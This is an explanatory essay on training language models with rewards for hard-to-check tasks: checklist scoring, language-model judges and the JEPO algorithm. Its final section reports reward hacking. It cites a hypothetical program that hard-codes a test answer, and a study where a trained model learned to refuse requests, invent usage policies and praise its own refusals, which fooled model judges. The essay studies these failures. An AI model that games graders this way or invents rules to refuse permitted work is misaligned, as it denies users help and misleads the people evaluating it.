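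All of these experiments used models well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and the sceptic of January 2025 left room for a different outcome at a larger scale. Systems trained by reinforcement learning can overfit to narrow tasks and then begin to generalise once the training tasks become diverse enough, as language models did when their text became more varied. The sceptic also suggested that a model good only at coding and mathematics could do much of the research needed to solve the remaining problems. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research, but it does not show that this research is closing the gap on ill-specified work.

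### Scoring against a checklist

If skill does not carry over to these tasks on its own, developers need a way to reward them directly. One method is to break a vague standard into specific questions. For a letter asking a landlord to fix a boiler, the checklist, or rubric, might ask whether the letter describes the fault, says when it began, requests a repair by a certain day, stays under 200 words and remains polite. A language model checks the letter against each item, and the reward depends on how many items the letter satisfies.

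Partial credit helps when every attempt fails. Suppose that four of 16 letters satisfy three of the five checklist items and the other twelve satisfy two. A pass-or-fail verifier would give all 16 zero, and GRPO would learn nothing. With the checklist, the four better letters each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as four correct answers out of 16 would get under pass-or-fail scoring.

*Soft-SVeRL* tested the idea with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 and applied by a separate model of 20 or 120 billion parameters. The trained model reached 84% to 85% on IF-Eval, which uses a program to check requirements such as length and required words. This is fairly convincing, because the model had received no such rule-based reward in training and so improved by a standard other than its judge's. But a program could have supplied that reward directly, so the result is weak evidence that the method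 works for qualities no program can check.

A checklist brings back a version of the human ceiling, because a person, or a model trained on human text, decides beforehand what a good answer contains. This is close to what Silver and Sutton mean by prejudgement. A letter that got a boiler fixed in some unexpected way would score badly. This limit matters much less when the checklist items are the user's actual requirements, but the best thing in an essay may well be something no list anticipated.

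### A strong model as the judge

A developer can also drop the list and let a reasoning model judge the response. Aggarwal and colleagues call their version RLLM, short for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. One use is for problems whose answers are exact but awkward to compare. For example, "|x| > 2" and "x < −2 or x > 2" describe the same numbers, but a simple matching rule can miss that.

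They trained a judge and then a student:

1. The student, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote 16 answers to each of many hard-to-check problems.
2. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled each answer right or wrong.
3. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to judge these answers through GRPO, with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label.
4. The student then trained on 3,000 problems with the judge's verdicts as its reward.

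The judge was trained with RLVR, like DeepSeek's proof grader. The table gives the student's average score on five mathematics competitions after different kinds of training.

| Source of the reward | Reference answers used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 35.2 |
| Best conventional reward model, which gives a score without reasoning | No | 36.1 |
| Rule-based verifier on hard-to-check problems | Yes | 35.7 |
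| Rule-based verifier on easy-to-check problems | Yes | 39.6 |
| The student's own starting model as judge | No | 38.8 |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, untrained | No | 41.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on the student's answers | No | 43.4 |

The gain of 8.2 points without any reference answers is a real extension of the method, since the result beats RLVR on problems that suit RLVR. I would not read much into gaps of a point or two, because many of the scores on one competition are exact multiples of 1/30. A single attempt at 30 questions would produce such scores, but the stated scoring procedure averages 16 attempts.

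Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge has to be clearly stronger than the student. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model as a judge of its own answers gave no further improvement (37.8, against 38.8 without the training). This is a problem for anyone hoping to go past human level, because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger judge to use. Without that training, the small model still improved itself by 3.6 points, so a judge of equal ability can still help, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

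In mathematics the judge's opinion stands in for a fact, and a better judge comes closer to that fact, so the ceiling is the judge's own error rate, which has no particular connection to human ability. Open-ended requests have no such fact. For these, Aggarwal and colleagues had the small model compare pairs of its own answers and score each from 0 to 10. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, while the best conventional reward model reached 43.0%. On ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts it rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, but one conventional reward model reached 15.8%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 picked the winners. The small model was therefore trained on one model's scores and evaluated by others, all of them trained on human writing and human preferences, so no stage would have favored a style of writing that people do not yet appreciate.

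### JEPO, which needs no verifier

Tang and colleagues remove the judge. Their algorithm, JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), needs only a question and a reference answer, which can be as long as a proof. The model writes several chains of thought. For each one, the algorithm computes how likely the model is to write the reference answer after it, and gives higher rewards to the chains that make that answer more likely.

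One of the paper's example problems is to find the value of c that gives the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 a radius of 1. Completing the squares gives 34 − c = 1, so c is 33. Suppose the model gives "33" a probability of 0.9 after one chain of thought and 0.3 after another, muddled one. The rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, about −0.11 and −1.20. The method subtracts the average reward of the other chains from each chain's reward, so the clear chain gets +1.10 and the muddled one −1.10. No program extracts or checks a final answer. In the same update, the model also learns by ordinary imitation to write the reference answer after each chain.

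The quantity JEPO would ideally increase is the overall probability of the reference answer a\* given the question x, averaged over all chains c. Sampling gives no unbiased estimate of how to raise its logarithm, so the algorithm raises a lower bound instead:

log π(a\* | x) = log E[π(a\* | x, c)] ≥ E[log π(a\* | x, c)].

In the example, the average probability is 0.6, whose logarithm is −0.51, while the average of the two logarithms is −0.65. A second version of the algorithm takes the logarithm after averaging over several chains, which brings the bound closer to the target.

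Tang and colleagues found JEPO as effective as RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers. On a mix of checkable and uncheckable data, JEPO did better because RLVR could use only the checkable part. JEPO also beat plain imitation on proofs, but the evaluation measured the probability the trained model assigned to reference proofs, not whether it could write correct proofs itself.

JEPO brings the human ceiling back more completely than either kind of judge. It rewards a chain of thought for making a given human answer likely, which is the pretraining objective with reasoning added before the answer. If the reference answer is wrong, JEPO favours reasoning that leads to the error, and if it is one writer's essay, a better essay gets no reward. The way around the ceiling that Yudkowsky proposed for prediction in general could apply here too, because some text records what happened rather than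 what somebody thought. If the reference answer were an experiment's result, JEPO would reward reasoning that predicts the result, whether or not any scientist had expected it. Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on mathematics and did not try this.

### Earning the reward without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a high score without accomplishing the intended task. It can happen even with a mechanical check. One of DeepSeek's training examples asks for a dictionary program that stores definitions and looks them up. The exercise shows it returning a definition for "Apple" and an error message for "Banana". If the tests covered only those two look-ups, a program that stored nothing and had the apple definition written into its code would pass.

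Better tests make reward hacking harder. DeepSeek generated tests and kept those that caught incorrect programs people had submitted to contest sites. But those people were trying to solve the problem, and a model trained to pass the tests may write incorrect programs of a kind no contestant would submit. Programmed checks on writing are cruder. A program can confirm that a reply has 300 words and mentions a keyword, but a model can pass that check with padding. The literature on this kind of reward hacking includes *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026).

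Learned graders make the problem much worse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test in which gpt-oss-120b served as the true standard. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, from 0 to 9, then used those judges to train other models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

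Training with the judges that did not reason produced the familiar pattern, in which scores from the training judge kept rising while scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. With the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but the researchers read the answers and found that the trained model had learned to refuse requests. It would claim that a request broke the usage policy, invent a policy to fit that request, and add a note assessing its own refusal as appropriate.

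This fooled judges the model had never trained against. On ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Aggarwal and colleagues used the same benchmark and judge to measure their gains in creative writing. Nothing suggests that their model won this way, but a win rate from a model judge cannot rule it out, so somebody has to read the answers. Early runs had produced score-seeking answers, so Liu and colleagues had already added a rule against them to the judging instructions.

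Reinforcement learning tends to exploit a learned grader's errors for two reasons. First, the grader learned from ordinary answers, so it is least reliable on unusual ones, and reinforcement learning keeps producing unusual answers and reinforcing those that score well. The same process that lets RLVR reinforce a method no person has used also reinforces answers that a bad grader wrongly scores well. Second, GRPO divides by the spread of the scores in a group, so it can magnify small differences. If 16 answers are equally good and the grader marginally prefers four of them for their phrasing, those four get an advantage of +1.73, as much as if they alone had been correct.

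Researchers still disagree about how accurate a verifier has to be. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a model on hard-to-check answers, using a small model as the verifier. The verifier agreed with human labels in 83% of a set of difficult cases, and the trained model's score fell from 13.3% to 9.5%. With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, which agreed in 95% of the same cases, the score rose to 31.8%. They conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title, which also calls post-training "robust to erroneous rewards".

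Both could be right about different errors. Suppose a verifier gives the wrong verdict at random in a share e of cases. Right answers then earn 1 − e on average and wrong ones e, a difference of 1 − 2e. If e is 17%, right answers still earn more, and the difference is about two-thirds of what a perfect verifier would give. If the errors always favour the same kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce that kind, and the error rate rises during training. A model that finishes below its starting point looks more like the second case. The verifier's accuracy before training does not distinguish the two. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally often after tuning but then produced very different models.

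DeepSeek avoided learned graders for mathematics, code and logic because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. For helpfulness it had no alternative. To build the grader, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers so that the grader would not simply learn to favor long ones. Even so, with longer training against this grader, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek therefore confined the preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

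Stopping early works because a model needs time to find a grader's weaknesses, but it also needs time to find new methods. R1-Zero's habit of writing "wait" and rethinking a step, for example, became common only after step 8,000. A developer who has to stop after 400 steps can bring a model closer to what its judge already rates highly, but gives it little chance to discover anything the judge would not have produced.
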